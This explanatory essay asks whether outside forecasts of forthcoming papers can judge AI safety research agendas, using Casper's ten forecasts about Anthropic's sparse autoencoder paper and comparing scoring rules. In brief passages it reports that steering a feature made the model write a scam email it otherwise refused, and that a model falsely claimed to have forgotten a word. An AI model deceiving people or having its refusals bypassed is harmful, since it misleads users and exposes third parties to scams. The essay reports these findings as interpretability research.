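# Can outside forecasts of forthcoming results help evaluate AI safety research agendas?

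## Why anyone would forecast research before it is published

Forecasting research results means stating how likely an unpublished study is to find or contain a given thing, then checking the forecast against the published study. Economists and psychologists have done this for many experiments, mostly to learn how surprising the results were. In AI safety, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, the main example is from May 2024, when the researcher Stephen Casper published ten forecasts about an unreleased paper from the AI company Anthropic. Whether people can guess a paper's contents matters less than whether their guesses can help anyone decide if a whole line of safety research is making progress.

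### Research agendas and the trouble with judging them

A research agenda is a line of work united by a claim about how it will make AI safer. It usually spans many papers and often several organisations. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, a survey of the field, lists an agenda's claim under "theory of change". In its entry on "pragmatic interpretability" (interpretability is the study of what goes on inside AI models), the claim is that researchers who apply light tools to concrete problems can quickly build monitors that detect, for instance, a model's hidden goals.

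The survey sorts research from the year to November 2025 into about 70 agendas, and *Methodology* acknowledges that the boundaries between them are loose. A shared method, a shared aim or a group of collaborators can define an agenda. The survey puts Anthropic's "circuits" work at the coherent end of the range and "iterative alignment", a huge body of work with no leader, at the other. A forecast about one paper is much more informative about an agenda with a team and a plan, like Anthropic's, than about one whose papers may come from people who have never met.

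Other parts of machine learning have a shared measure of progress. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, an essay by an alignment researcher, gives the example of people who design model architectures. They try to lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and they agree that a lower number is probably progress. Alignment researchers have no such number. They argue about which research bets are working and defer to a small group of prominent colleagues. A project gets "one bit of supervision", which is how well people receive the finished paper.

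An agenda's benefits are also a long way off. Anthropic's interpretability team historically pursued a long-term agenda of fully understanding neural networks by breaking them into interpretable parts, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey writes that over the past year the team has moved substantially towards work that should matter for safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar pivot in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Neither team said it shifted simply because the old agenda had failed; Lindsey's reasons include a growing need to investigate misbehaviour in current models. So an outsider who asked in 2024 whether the long-term agenda was working would have seen a change of direction by 2026 but still had no answer. A clear answer may never come, because even success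 or failure at reducing the risk could be hard to recognise, as *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* argues.

Outsiders see what the teams choose to show them. Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish on their own website without waiting for journal review. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), the paper that Casper's forecasts concerned, withheld the size of the model studied and left the units off certain plots, for safety and competitive reasons. The same website carries short informal updates. The one by Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, asks readers to treat the results like remarks at a lab meeting "rather than a mature paper" and notes that some such results will probably never become papers. This is candid and useful to specialists, but readers who want to count successes still can't tell how many attempts were made. Outside criticism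 fills only some of the gap. The survey's compilers found technical critiques "somewhat rare", though they suspect that they missed many.

### Why readers think they knew it already

Even if every result were public, readers would have trouble weighing them, because a known result looks more predictable than it was. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) defines the bias this way and distinguishes three levels of it: people misremember their earlier judgment ("I said it would happen"), see the event as inevitable, or believe they could have foreseen it. A funder can reasonably let a published paper guide the next grant, but it is a mistake to conclude in hindsight that the paper told nobody anything new.

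In 1949, the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld showed that false findings can seem obvious when they come with a common-sense explanation. Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms* retells his example. In a review of a vast study of American soldiers in the Second World War, Lazarsfeld listed some findings and explained each one. For instance, men from the countryside had been in better spirits than men from cities because they were used to hardship, and southerners had coped better with tropical heat. He then told readers that the findings were false. Men from cities had been in better spirits, and southerners had coped no better with the heat.

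Psychologists have tested this with research results. *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) summarises a 1977 experiment by Slovic and Fischhoff in which all participants read how a study worked, but only some learned its result. Those who knew the result found it less surprising and thought it more likely to replicate. FORRT's replication catalogue entry, *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, records a successful replication with 608 people and an average difference of 0.40 standard deviations, a moderate effect.

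Other tests of hindsight bias have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful replication (890 people) and two failed replications of Fischhoff's original 1975 experiment. Munnich and colleagues found little bias in two experiments of their own, one with 112 online workers and one with 166 students. Every participant had to explain how the study could have come out differently before rating it, and the researchers suspect this removed the bias. Slovic and Fischhoff had earlier tried a similar exercise, which weakened the bias but did not eliminate it.

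Few people do that exercise when they read a paper. Instead, the paper gives them an explanation along with its result, and in a 1995 study by Wong, which Munnich and colleagues also describe, explanations made findings about teaching methods seem more obvious. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect. A dated, written forecast avoids the problem however large the bias is, because nobody has to reconstruct what they used to think.

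### What a forecast consists of

Suppose a laboratory announces a paper on a lie detector for chatbots, a program that reads a model's internal activity and flags statements the model represents as false. A reader writes down a 70 per cent chance that the paper will include a test on another company's model. This is an outside forecast, a probability or number for a coming result, stated before publication by someone who is not on the team. The reader also sets a resolution criterion, which is a rule for settling the question. The answer is yes if the first public version gives at least one accuracy figure for such a model, in the main text or an appendix. Under this rule, an anecdote in a footnote would not be enough.

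Whether the paper includes the test reveals little about whether 70 per cent was a good estimate, because judging that takes many forecasts. A reader is well calibrated if about 70 in every 100 things they call 70 per cent likely happen.

Besides forecasting what the paper will contain, the reader could forecast how large an effect will be, for example that the detector will catch 15 percentage points more lies than a simpler method. Social scientists often ask for such forecasts. In *Forecasting Research Results*, a talk about a platform for collecting them, the economist Eva Vivalt wants forecasters to say whether a cash-transfer programme will raise school enrolment by five points or six, and how sure they are. Her collaborator Dean Karlan likes a blunter question for policymakers, which is whether the programme will work.

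Numerical forecasts carry more information than a yes or no, but the format of the question can shift them. *Forecasting the Results of Experiments* (DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt, 2020) collected 772 predictions from 106 people about three field experiments whose results nobody yet knew. In one, in Mozambique, community workers visited households to encourage HIV testing, and the average forecast was that testing would rise by 0.23 standard deviations. Across the three experiments, forecasts averaged 0.12 standard deviations among respondents whose answer slider ran to half a standard deviation in each direction, and 0.21 among those whose slider ran to a full standard deviation.

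Forecasting a paper's contents or the size of an effect does not test an agenda's central claim about safety, because a paper can contain everything readers expected without supporting or weakening that claim. To test it, the reader needs a conditional forecast, which states what will follow if a result comes out a certain way. For example, the reader might give a 30 per cent chance that, if the lie detector beats the simpler method, the laboratory will use it within a year to check a new model before release. If the detector loses, the forecast is not scored.

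Some results are hard to measure or to specify in advance. In the discussion under the "numbers-go-up" essay, one critic objected that great science brings new ways of understanding a subject, and that nobody can compare these numerically with the old ones. The reply was that a real insight should at least let people solve a problem that nobody else can, as the atomic physicists of 1945 did, even if they can only pick the problem afterwards. The critic answered that the bigger an advance is, the harder it is to specify in advance which problems it will solve. Predicting which puzzles in biology Darwin's theory would settle, the critic said, was about as hard as coming up with the theory. A problem picked afterwards may still test an insight, but it is little help to forecasters, who have to write their questions beforehand and so will tend to ask about the kinds of result they can already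 describe.

An outside forecast also differs from a commitment researchers make in advance, such as a registered report, which is a paper that a journal accepts on its question and methods before the results are known. A team that breaks its own commitment owes an explanation, while a missed forecast may reflect only on the forecaster, who may have misread the team's aims. However, a team has usually seen its results by the time it announces a paper, so it can no longer provide an honest record of what people expected.

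### The case that three economists made in 2019

The best-known argument for collecting such records comes from DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019), in *Predict science to improve science*, and one of its three parts concerns novelty. Scientists judge a result partly by how far it departs from what their field believed, but they rarely record those beliefs beforehand, and hindsight distorts the answers if they ask later. Forecasts give them a baseline. In *Predicting research results can mean better science and better advice*, published in The Conversation, Vivalt adds that a surprising result may mean that something went wrong in the study or, if the design was sound and the finding replicates, that experts had misunderstood how the world works.

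They also wanted to help null results, where a study detects no effect, which journal editors tend to find dull. If experts expected a sizeable effect and a careful study finds none, that is news, and dated forecasts show that the result was unexpected. This may be the most useful part of the argument for AI safety, where a laboratory that publishes on its own website has little reason to advertise that a favoured method did nothing.

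Last, forecasts can help researchers choose what to test. The three economists imagine a team helping a city recruit a more diverse police force. The team has a dozen ideas for reaching applicants but a sample large enough to test only three. With forecasts, it could drop the ideas that are unlikely to work, or pick those it would learn the most from testing. Vivalt notes that this use conflicts with the others on timing. Researchers who want to improve a design need the forecasts early, while those who want to show that they did not adjust their analysis to fit expectations should see them late. The platform therefore records when a team received them.

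All this concerns single studies, not the quality of the people who run them. Surprising results don't by themselves show that research is going well, and claiming that they do needs a separate argument, since an agenda that makes steady, expected progress would produce few surprises. The crowd's expectation is also not a standard of truth. Brian Nosek, who heads the Center for Open Science, told Behavioral Scientist that agreement does not make a belief correct, and that science still has to make room for iconoclasts.

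### Sparse autoencoders and baselines

Casper's forecasts were about a particular tool, the sparse autoencoder. While a language model processes text, its internal activity is a long list of numbers, and the individual units, or neurons, can be hard to read. A famous one in an image model responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on the first one's activity. Its first half, the encoder, turns the list into a much longer list of "features", nearly all of them zero at any moment. Its second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original from the few that are active:

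x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here x is the model's activity, b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction, and each f is the strength of one feature. Training reduces both the squared error in reconstructing x and a penalty on the features' total activity. The penalty keeps most features inactive, in the hope that a person can interpret each feature that remains active.

Templeton and colleagues trained three of these on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models. The largest had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active for any one token (a word or piece of a word). One feature responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. The reconstructions captured at least 65 per cent of the variance in the model's activity, leaving up to 35 per cent unexplained. The researchers described the work as "very preliminary" and cautioned that finding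 a feature for lying does not show that the model lies. More recently, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata has questioned the premise of this work, arguing as a working hypothesis that most neurons are legible without such untangling.

A feature can be readable without being useful. Testing its usefulness requires a baseline, the simpler or established method that a new method has to beat on the same task. If a sparse autoencoder detects 90 per cent of harmful requests and a list of keywords detects 92, the autoencoder has not beaten the baseline. Whether a method passes can depend on which baseline is chosen. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used individual neurons to detect harmful text and found that the neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

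Simple methods beat complex ones often enough to be a serious concern. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cited Anthropic's work on models that notice when someone is testing them, where simply steering the model's internal activity worked better than complex methods. New tools sometimes win, too. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, reported that AI agents with their tool outperformed baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. It is therefore worth asking forecasters whether a forthcoming paper will beat a baseline, provided the question names the baseline.

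### What has to hold before a forecast can judge an agenda

The imaginary reader's 70 per cent forecast can support a verdict on the laboratory's agenda only if several conditions all hold. The questions must be clear enough that two people reading the paper would give the same answers. The forecasters must know the field, or their errors will mostly reflect their own ignorance. The scoring must be fair to forecasters who state what they believe, and to a paper that did something valuable nobody thought to ask about. The inference from paper to agenda must also be valid. A missing test on another company's model could mean that the detector fails there, or only that the team ran out of time. Finally, the researchers must not choose experiments just to satisfy the forecast questions. A team that has read the reader's forecast can add one hasty test on a rival's model and report a single accuracy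 figure in an appendix, which changes the answer from no to yes without the team learning anything about lies.

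## Ten forecasts about one interpretability paper, and how to score them

In the spring of 2024, people who followed Anthropic's interpretability team knew that a big paper on sparse autoencoders was coming. The team had published a first study the previous October, in which it extracted readable features from a one-layer language model, far smaller than commercial systems. On 5 May, Stephen Casper posted ten forecasts about the next paper and promised to report afterwards what he got right and wrong.

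Casper had written a series of essays that judged interpretability by its usefulness to engineers, and his forecasts applied the same standard. He thought the paper would contain "some promising proofs of concept" but would probably not show sparse autoencoders beating existing tools at a practical task. *I am the Golden Gate Bridge* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2024), a commentary on the paper, reprinted the ten forecasts with Casper's reasons. The table restates the forecasts in plain words. Its last two columns show how Casper marked the paper after its release and the points the paper earned under his scoring formula.

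| | What the paper would do | Probability | Done? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Have people look at the texts that activate a feature and judge whether they share a theme (an "eye test") | 99% | Yes | +0.01 |
| 2 | Pick features that look meaningful, turn them up or down while the model runs, and see whether its behaviour changes to match | 95% | Yes | +0.05 |
| 3 | Demonstrate a useful type of task, such as diagnosing a fault in a model, on a hand-picked example | 80% | Yes | +0.20 |
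| 4 | Adapt a model to a new job by adjusting a few numbers attached to its features, and beat LoRA, a standard cheap way of adapting models | 20% | No | −0.20 |
| 5 | Show that a model loses unwanted abilities when its activity passes through an autoencoder that never met them in training | 20% | No | −0.20 |
| 6 | Find and remove a harmful behaviour that the autoencoder's training data did contain | 25% | No | −0.25 |
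| 7 | Find and fix a new fault that the training data did not contain | 5% | No | −0.05 |
| 8 | Detect unusual events, such as a user tricking the model into breaking its rules, from how badly the autoencoder reconstructs the model's activity | 15% | No | −0.15 |
| 9 | Train the model to behave well even while someone disturbs its features | 10% | No | −0.10 |
| 10 | Make a set of changes to the model's behaviour that nobody had picked by looking at the features first | 5% | No | −0.05 |
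| | Total | 3.74 expected | 3 | −0.74 |

Casper expected the first three results because other researchers had already done similar work. For most of the other seven, he wanted a comparison with a baseline. A sparse autoencoder that flagged unusual inputs (item 8) would have to do so better than a non-sparse one, and one that helped remove a harmful behaviour (item 6) would have to compete with simply screening the training data.

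Some of the seven would have meant much more than others. Casper said that items 4 and 5 might be useful but would not really be interpretability. Item 7 would have left him "really impressed", because it would suggest that the autoencoder had captured something general about the network. His probabilities also combined guesses about what the team would try and what would work. He gave item 9 only 10 per cent partly because he thought Anthropic was interested in the idea but not working on it.

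### The paper and the verdict

Templeton and colleagues published their paper on 21 May. To show that features had readable meanings, they printed some of the texts that activated each most strongly. For four features, they also had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the text fitted the proposed meaning, using about 1,000 activations per feature. To show that features affected behaviour, they forced features to unnatural strengths. When they set a scam-email feature to ten times its maximum, the model wrote a scam email it otherwise refused to write. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the company also put a demonstration version built around the Golden Gate Bridge feature online for 24 hours.

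The closest thing to a safety application was a small case study of deception. The researchers asked the model to forget a word, and it claimed to have done so, although its architecture makes forgetting impossible. When they raised a feature for internal conflict to twice its maximum activation, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget. Raising a feature for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer.

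The same day, Casper (2024) wrote in *EIS XIII* that the paper was "full of brilliant experiments and interesting insights" but had underperformed his expectations. He counted the work on safety-relevant features towards item 3 but not item 6, which required a competitive result. By his count, the paper had done three of the ten items. He wrote on social media that he had been "10 for 10", since the paper had done every item he had thought more likely than not and none of the others.

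His formula for scoring the paper was simple. If he had given an item probability p, the paper earned 1 − p points for doing it and lost p points for not doing it. Added up over all the items, this is the number of things done minus the sum of the probabilities:

paper score = 3 − 3.74 = −0.74

The three successes earned only 0.26 points between them because Casper had been nearly sure of them, and the seven absences cost exactly 1.00.

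He then raised a much more serious worry, that Anthropic's recent interpretability research might be better explained as "safety washing" than as practical safety work. Safety washing here means research that earns a company credit for safety on social media, in the news and with governments without doing much to make AI safer. He objected to the paper's broad claims, such as that sparse autoencoders "produce interpretable features for large models", and to its omission of earlier work on features whose apparent meanings are illusions. He noted that Anthropic did not put such papers through peer review, which might have caught these problems. As an example of the consequences, he cited the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had told the UK parliament that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem, the difficulty of knowing why an AI model does what it does.

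Commenters on Casper's post thought he was blaming the wrong company. One pointed out that Anthropic's researchers had clearly said the problem was far from solved, and another said the investors were lying, not misled. Casper accepted most of this but replied that such misconceptions come from somewhere, and that researchers could reasonably write more defensively. Mowshowitz was confident that the team wanted to make AI safer, though he too worried that Anthropic had overstated its results.

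The forecasts have almost no bearing on this dispute. A sincere team and a cynical one could both have published a paper that did three of the ten things, and Casper's evidence for safety washing was how the company described and publicised its work. He did not present the score as proof of bad motives, but he put it next to the accusation of safety washing, and a reader could easily take it as support.

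### The case for showing that the method scales

None of the ten forecasts covered the paper's main result, so the paper score gave no credit for it. Templeton and colleagues wrote that after the first study "a major concern" was that the method might not work on state-of-the-art models, in which case it could not contribute to safety in practice. They didn't know whether the obstacle would be engineering or some deeper difference in how large models operate. They then found readable features in a commercial model, and reported that the training error fell in a regular way as they used more computing power.

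Several people defended the work on these grounds. A commenter on Casper's post could imagine researchers having argued beforehand that the method would do worse on large models, or that it would do better. The commenter also noted that independent researchers could run some of the experiments on Casper's list but not the scaling experiment, which needed Anthropic's model. That is a good reason for Anthropic to have run the scaling experiment first, and it makes a list of things anyone might do with sparse autoencoders a poor guide to what this team should have done.

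Mowshowitz thought Casper was holding the paper to an unreasonable standard. He said Casper was asking whether the technique beat the alternatives, while Anthropic was asking whether it worked and what it could do. He also reprinted two replies. John Pressman, another commentator, argued that the usual way of steering a model imposes the researcher's own concepts on it, while a sparse autoencoder can reveal which concepts the model has learned. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, said the point was to understand the tool and show that it scaled. He thought much of the hype came from people who had never seen anyone steer a model before, and that the steering differed from earlier work "in degree not kind".

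*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of reading notes, welcomed the approach's success on a production-scale model but raised concerns about naming a feature after the texts that activate it most strongly. According to the notes, most of the time when the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Other readers suspected that the team had shown off its best examples. Mowshowitz relayed a researcher's assurance that it had not, and pointed out that Anthropic had published 3,000 randomly chosen features.

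The defence does not answer Casper's complaint about baselines, which Templeton and colleagues largely conceded. Their one comparison covered only a few case studies. They built a simple rival to a feature by subtracting the model's activity on one or more examples without the concept from its activity on examples with it. They could not interpret any of these directions, and in most cases could not use them to steer the model, even where the feature worked. But each rival was built from only a handful of examples. They said that the negative results did not show such methods to be useless, and that they had not rigorously tested their features against other ways of steering. A commenter on Casper's post suggested they could have tested whether changing the features for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) altered the model's scores on existing sycophancy tests.

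Mowshowitz expected most of the missing achievements to arrive within a year, and he opened a question about them on Manifold, a play-money prediction market. The question, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, was whether anyone would publicly accomplish eight of the ten by 26 May 2025, on a model roughly as good as Claude 3 Sonnet or better. Three were already done, so a Yes required five of the remaining seven. The market resolved to No, which counts against his optimism but doesn't prove him wrong, since four would have been "most" of seven.

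### How far below expectation was the paper?

A score of −0.74 sounds like a clear disappointment, but it has to be set against how much such a score would vary by luck. Suppose that Casper's probabilities were exactly right and that the ten items were independent, so that doing one made no other more or less likely. The number of things done would then average 3.74. Its variance, a measure of spread, is the sum of p(1 − p) over the ten items:

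variance = 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.05 + … + 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 1.04

The standard deviation is the square root of this, about 1.02, so the paper's shortfall of 0.74 was about 0.73 standard deviations. Researchers commonly start to take a gap seriously at about two.

Casper's numbers imply a 35 per cent chance that the paper would do exactly three things, and the same chance that it would do exactly four. The chance of three or fewer was 43 per cent. A total of two or fewer would have been more surprising, with a chance of 9 per cent.

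Nor was it strange that none of the seven unlikely things happened. Casper thought each of them improbable, and the chance that all seven would fail to appear was

0.80 × 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.33

or one in three. By his own lights, a paper that did none of the impressive things was a fairly ordinary outcome. In fact, the exact pattern that occurred, with the first three done and the rest not, was the single most likely of the 1,024 possible patterns. Its probability was about 25 per cent.

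This explains how Casper could be right about every item and still find the paper disappointing. He was "10 for 10" because all seven long shots failed, but those failures also lowered the paper's score by a full point. Anyone who lists many long shots and a few near-certainties will usually give a negative score to the paper they thought most likely. The average of 3.74 is higher only because a long shot occasionally succeeds.

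The score is also coarse. The paper would score −0.74 for doing three of the things and +0.26 for doing four, so it could not have scored zero. If Casper had judged item 6 more generously, the same paper would have "outperformed" rather than "underperformed".

### Scoring the forecaster

Statisticians have well-tested ways to score a forecaster. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace them to weather forecasting and to a 1950 paper by Brier, who wanted a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". The Brier score for one event is the squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

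Brier score = (p − y)²

The Brier score for a set of forecasts is the average penalty, and lower is better. Casper's largest penalty was 0.25² = 0.0625, on item 6, where he gave a 25 per cent chance to a result that did not happen. His ten penalties add up to 0.2226, so his Brier score was about 0.022. Someone who answered 50 per cent to everything would have scored 0.25.

Casper did better than his own probabilities implied. If they were exactly right, his average penalty should have been around 0.10, because an event given a 20 per cent chance should still happen one time in five. About 1.3 of the ten items should have gone against him, and none did. This might mean that his forecasts were too cautious, but the evidence is weak, because he had a 25 per cent chance of getting all ten right even if his probabilities were correct. The questions also varied in difficulty, and few people who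 knew the field would have doubted that the paper would include an eye test. Waghmare and Ziegel describe the fair comparison as one between two forecasters' average scores on the same events.

Brier's rule is worth using because it is proper, meaning that forecasters expect their best score when they state what they believe. The proof takes two lines. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but announces p. With probability q the penalty will be (1 − p)², and with probability 1 − q it will be p², so

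expected penalty = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster cannot control the second term, and the first is smallest, at zero, when p equals q. Someone who believes the chance is 20 per cent expects a penalty of 0.16 for saying so, 0.20 for saying zero and 0.25 for saying 50 per cent. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) describes this benefit as implicitly enforcing "honest and careful forecasts". Taking more care also lowers the expected penalty if it brings the forecast closer to the true probability.

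The other common choice is the logarithmic score, which is also proper. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. On item 6, Casper gave 75 per cent to the outcome that occurred, so his penalty is −ln 0.75, or 0.29. His total over the ten items is 1.39. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) notes that, if the events are independent, the total is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to everything turning out as it did. For Casper, that probability is e^−1.39, or 0.25, the same 25 per cent as before.

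The two rules differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. If the paper had contained no eye test, Casper's 99 per cent would have earned a Brier penalty of 0.98, out of a maximum of 1. The logarithmic penalty would have been 4.6, and for a forecast of 100 per cent it would have been infinite. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) notes that the logarithmic rule has been criticised because its penalty has no limit. The two rules can also rank forecasters differently. Suppose two events both happen, and one forecaster gave them 100 per cent and 1 per cent while another gave each 29 per cent. The first has a slightly better average Brier score, 0.49 against 0.50, but the second has a much better average logarithmic score, 1.24 against 2.30. The Brier score probably suits research forecasts better, because one careless 100 per cent doesn't outweigh a long record.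 A funder might prefer the logarithmic score if their main worry is being told that something is impossible shortly before it happens.

Casper's "10 for 10" counts how many forecasts fell on the right side of 50 per cent, which is a cruder method. A forecaster who said 51 per cent for the first three items and 49 per cent for the rest would also have gone ten for ten, with a Brier score of 0.24, hardly better than answering 50 per cent throughout. Forecasters scored this way have no reason to lie, but they also have no reason to be precise, because all forecasts on the same side of 50 per cent count the same.

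### Why almost any paper can be made to fail

The paper score works differently. For an item with true probability q, to which the forecaster gave p, the paper can expect to earn

q(1 − p) − (1 − q)p = q − p

Each percentage point added to a forecast takes a point off the paper's score, across the whole range of p. A forecaster can therefore make the paper look as bad as possible by forecasting 100 per cent for everything, or as good as possible by forecasting zero. In the table below, five imaginary or real forecasters judge the same paper on the same three things it did.

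| Forecaster | Things expected | Paper score | Forecaster's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casper | 3.74 | −0.74 | 0.022 |
| A sceptic who agrees with Casper on items 1–3 and gives 1% to each of the rest | 2.81 | +0.19 | 0.004 |
| An enthusiast who agrees on items 1–3 and gives 50% to each of the rest | 6.24 | −3.24 | 0.18 |
| A hostile critic who gives 100% to everything | 10 | −7 | 0.70 |
| A loyal friend of the laboratory who gives 0% to everything | 0 | +3 | 0.30 |

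The sceptic expected less of the research than Casper did, forecast it more accurately, and would have had to say that the paper exceeded expectations. The enthusiast, who may have believed in the agenda more than anyone, gives the paper a terrible mark. This would be a perverse way to compare agendas, because the fields with the most hopeful followers would look the worst.

There is no sign that Casper inflated his numbers. If he had, his Brier score would have been worse, as the critic's is. He disclosed the formula and published the forecasts sixteen days before the paper came out, so anyone could check the calculation. The measure would become a problem if a funder adopted it and the forecasters knew.

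An honest, well-calibrated forecaster has p equal to q on average, so the expected score of a paper they judge is zero, however good or bad the research is. A commenter on Casper's post compared this scoring to the stock market, where a profitable company's shares fall if its profits are lower than investors had hoped. The comparison is fair, but share prices come from many people with money at stake, while Casper's expectations came from one person. A negative score from a single forecaster may mean that the paper was disappointing or that the forecaster was too hopeful, and the score alone can't show which.

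### Repairing the paper score

An obvious first step is to ask several people for forecasts and score each person with a proper scoring rule. The hostile critic can still say 100 per cent to everything, but would get a poor Brier score of 0.70, and whoever combines the forecasts can give little weight to people with poor records. Taking the median also helps, because one extreme answer among a dozen barely moves it. This works as long as the forecasters care more about their own records than about the fate of the paper, but someone who forecasts only once, to attack the paper, has no record to protect.

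Adding forecasters does not reduce the role of luck in the outcomes. If a hundred people had given the same forecasts as Casper, the paper would still have done three of the ten things, against an expected 3.74 with a standard deviation of 1.02.

The second step is to measure and correct for the forecasters' usual optimism, since forecasts of research results are often too high. Suppose a group's probabilities on 100 earlier questions about comparable papers added up to 40, and 32 of the events happened. The group's forecasts were too high by an average of 0.08 per question, or 0.80 over ten questions. Adding 0.80 to Casper's −0.74 would give +0.06. The correction is uncertain by about 0.3 in this example, but it could easily decide whether a paper passes or fails.

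The 100 earlier questions should come from other agendas with papers of a similar kind. If they were all about sparse autoencoders, and that whole line of work had been falling short of expectations, the correction would treat the shortfall as the forecasters' error and remove it, making the agenda look normal. With questions from other agendas, a funder would learn whether an agenda falls short of expectations more than similar ones do.

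The items also need weights, because Casper's formula gives extra credit for doing unlikely things, whether or not they are important. Fixing a fault that wasn't in the autoencoder's training data and making a batch of arbitrary edits would each have earned 0.95 points, though Casper was much more excited by the first. If he had said beforehand that items 6 and 7, the two about finding and fixing faults, should count five times as much as the others, the paper's score would have dropped to −1.94. But the standard deviation would have risen to 2.58, so the result would have been at least as easy to attribute to chance.

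Weights matter more when the list is missing an item. For example, Casper could have added an eleventh forecast, giving a 70 per cent chance that the paper would find readable features in a production-scale model. Finding them would have added 0.30 points and raised the total to −0.44, or to +0.16 if the item had triple weight. Nobody can now say what probability Casper would have given or what weight the item deserved, so both have to be written down in advance. The people who choose the weights should probably include a supporter of the agenda, because supporters and critics will differ most over which results matter.

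The assumption of independence is also hard to believe for this list. A team trying to show that its tool is useful will probably run several competitive tests, while a team trying to show that its tool scales may run none. To some extent, Casper's seven unlikely items all depended on whether this would be a paper about applications. Casper used the same measure for a second set of forecasts that October and acknowledged then that such items are not independent. Correlation leaves the expected count at 3.74 but makes extreme totals more common. If every pair among the seven had a modest correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation would rise from 1.02 to 1.40, and the shortfall would shrink from 0.73 to 0.53 standard deviations.

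Finally, ten questions are too few. Casper's paper fell short by 0.074 per question, and the outcome of a typical question on his list varies around its forecast with a standard deviation of 0.32. The average over n independent questions has a standard error of 0.32 divided by the square root of n. To put a shortfall of 0.074 two standard errors away from zero, a forecaster needs

2 × 0.322 / √n = 0.074

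which gives n of about 76. Even that is a minimum. If an agenda really did fall short by 0.074 per question, a set of 76 would reveal it only about half the time, because luck would push the measured gap below the line in the other half. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, forecasters would need roughly 150 questions.

At ten questions a paper, forecasters would need eight papers to reach 76 questions. With the modest correlation above, they would need about fifteen, even if each paper's results were independent of the last. Anthropic's first study came out eight months before the one that Casper forecast. At that pace, eight papers would take more than five years and fifteen would take ten. Forecasters could collect enough questions sooner by including the smaller papers and updates that the team publishes in between, or by pooling papers from several laboratories that use the same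 tool. But pooling would give evidence about the tool, and much less about any one team's plan for it.

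## Deciding in advance what will count as success

Seventy-six questions are worth collecting only if people who read the papers agree on the answers. Casper's first ten forecasts left much to his own judgment. In the full wording of item 6, reprinted on Manifold, he wrote that fixing a harmful behaviour would have to compete with data screening "in order to be useful". A reader could take this comparison as part of the forecast or as a comment on how useful the result would be. Casper treated it as part of the forecast when he marked the paper, but nobody else could have been sure that he would.

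### Turning a vague claim into a question

The claim that sparse autoencoders will prove useful could mean several things, as a five-level scale of interpretability work that Casper published in October 2024 shows. At the first level, researchers merely assert an interpretation, and at the second they check it with a simple prediction. At the third, they do a useful type of task on a toy or hand-picked example, and Casper put Golden Gate Claude here. The fourth requires a tool that does a job competitively or does one that other methods can't. Casper thought interpretability had barely reached this level, with a 2023 study that found new concepts inside the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to skilled players. The fifth requires a net benefit for safety, which he thought no work had achieved. Someone who means the third level by "useful" would have called the claim true in May 2024,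 but someone who means the fifth would not have.

The question therefore needs an event, and the easiest way to get one is to name a task. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, chose probing, in which a small classifier reads a model's internal activity and reports whether the text has some property. They compared sparse autoencoders with existing methods under difficult conditions, such as scarce examples or wrong labels. Borrowing their approach gives a first draft:

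*A classifier built on sparse autoencoder features will detect harmful requests to a language model.*

Two strangers could still disagree, because nearly any classifier detects some harmful requests. The second draft adds a baseline:

*It will catch more of them than logistic regression, a simple standard classifier, applied to the same model's raw activity.*

A question about whether one method will catch more cases than another needs a minimum margin. It also has to fix the rate of false alarms, because a classifier can catch everything by flagging everything. Both methods should get the same training examples, or the comparison may only show which one had more data.

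Stronger baselines can also be found after a study is published. Casper admired a 2024 study by Marks and colleagues, who used sparse autoencoders to remove a gender bias from a small model without labels that separated gender from what they wanted to predict. Researchers later found that deleting gendered words did well on the same task. A question about beating "the best baseline" might have resolved Yes when the study came out and looked wrong a year later. It is safer to name the baseline in the question and separately record any stronger ones found later.

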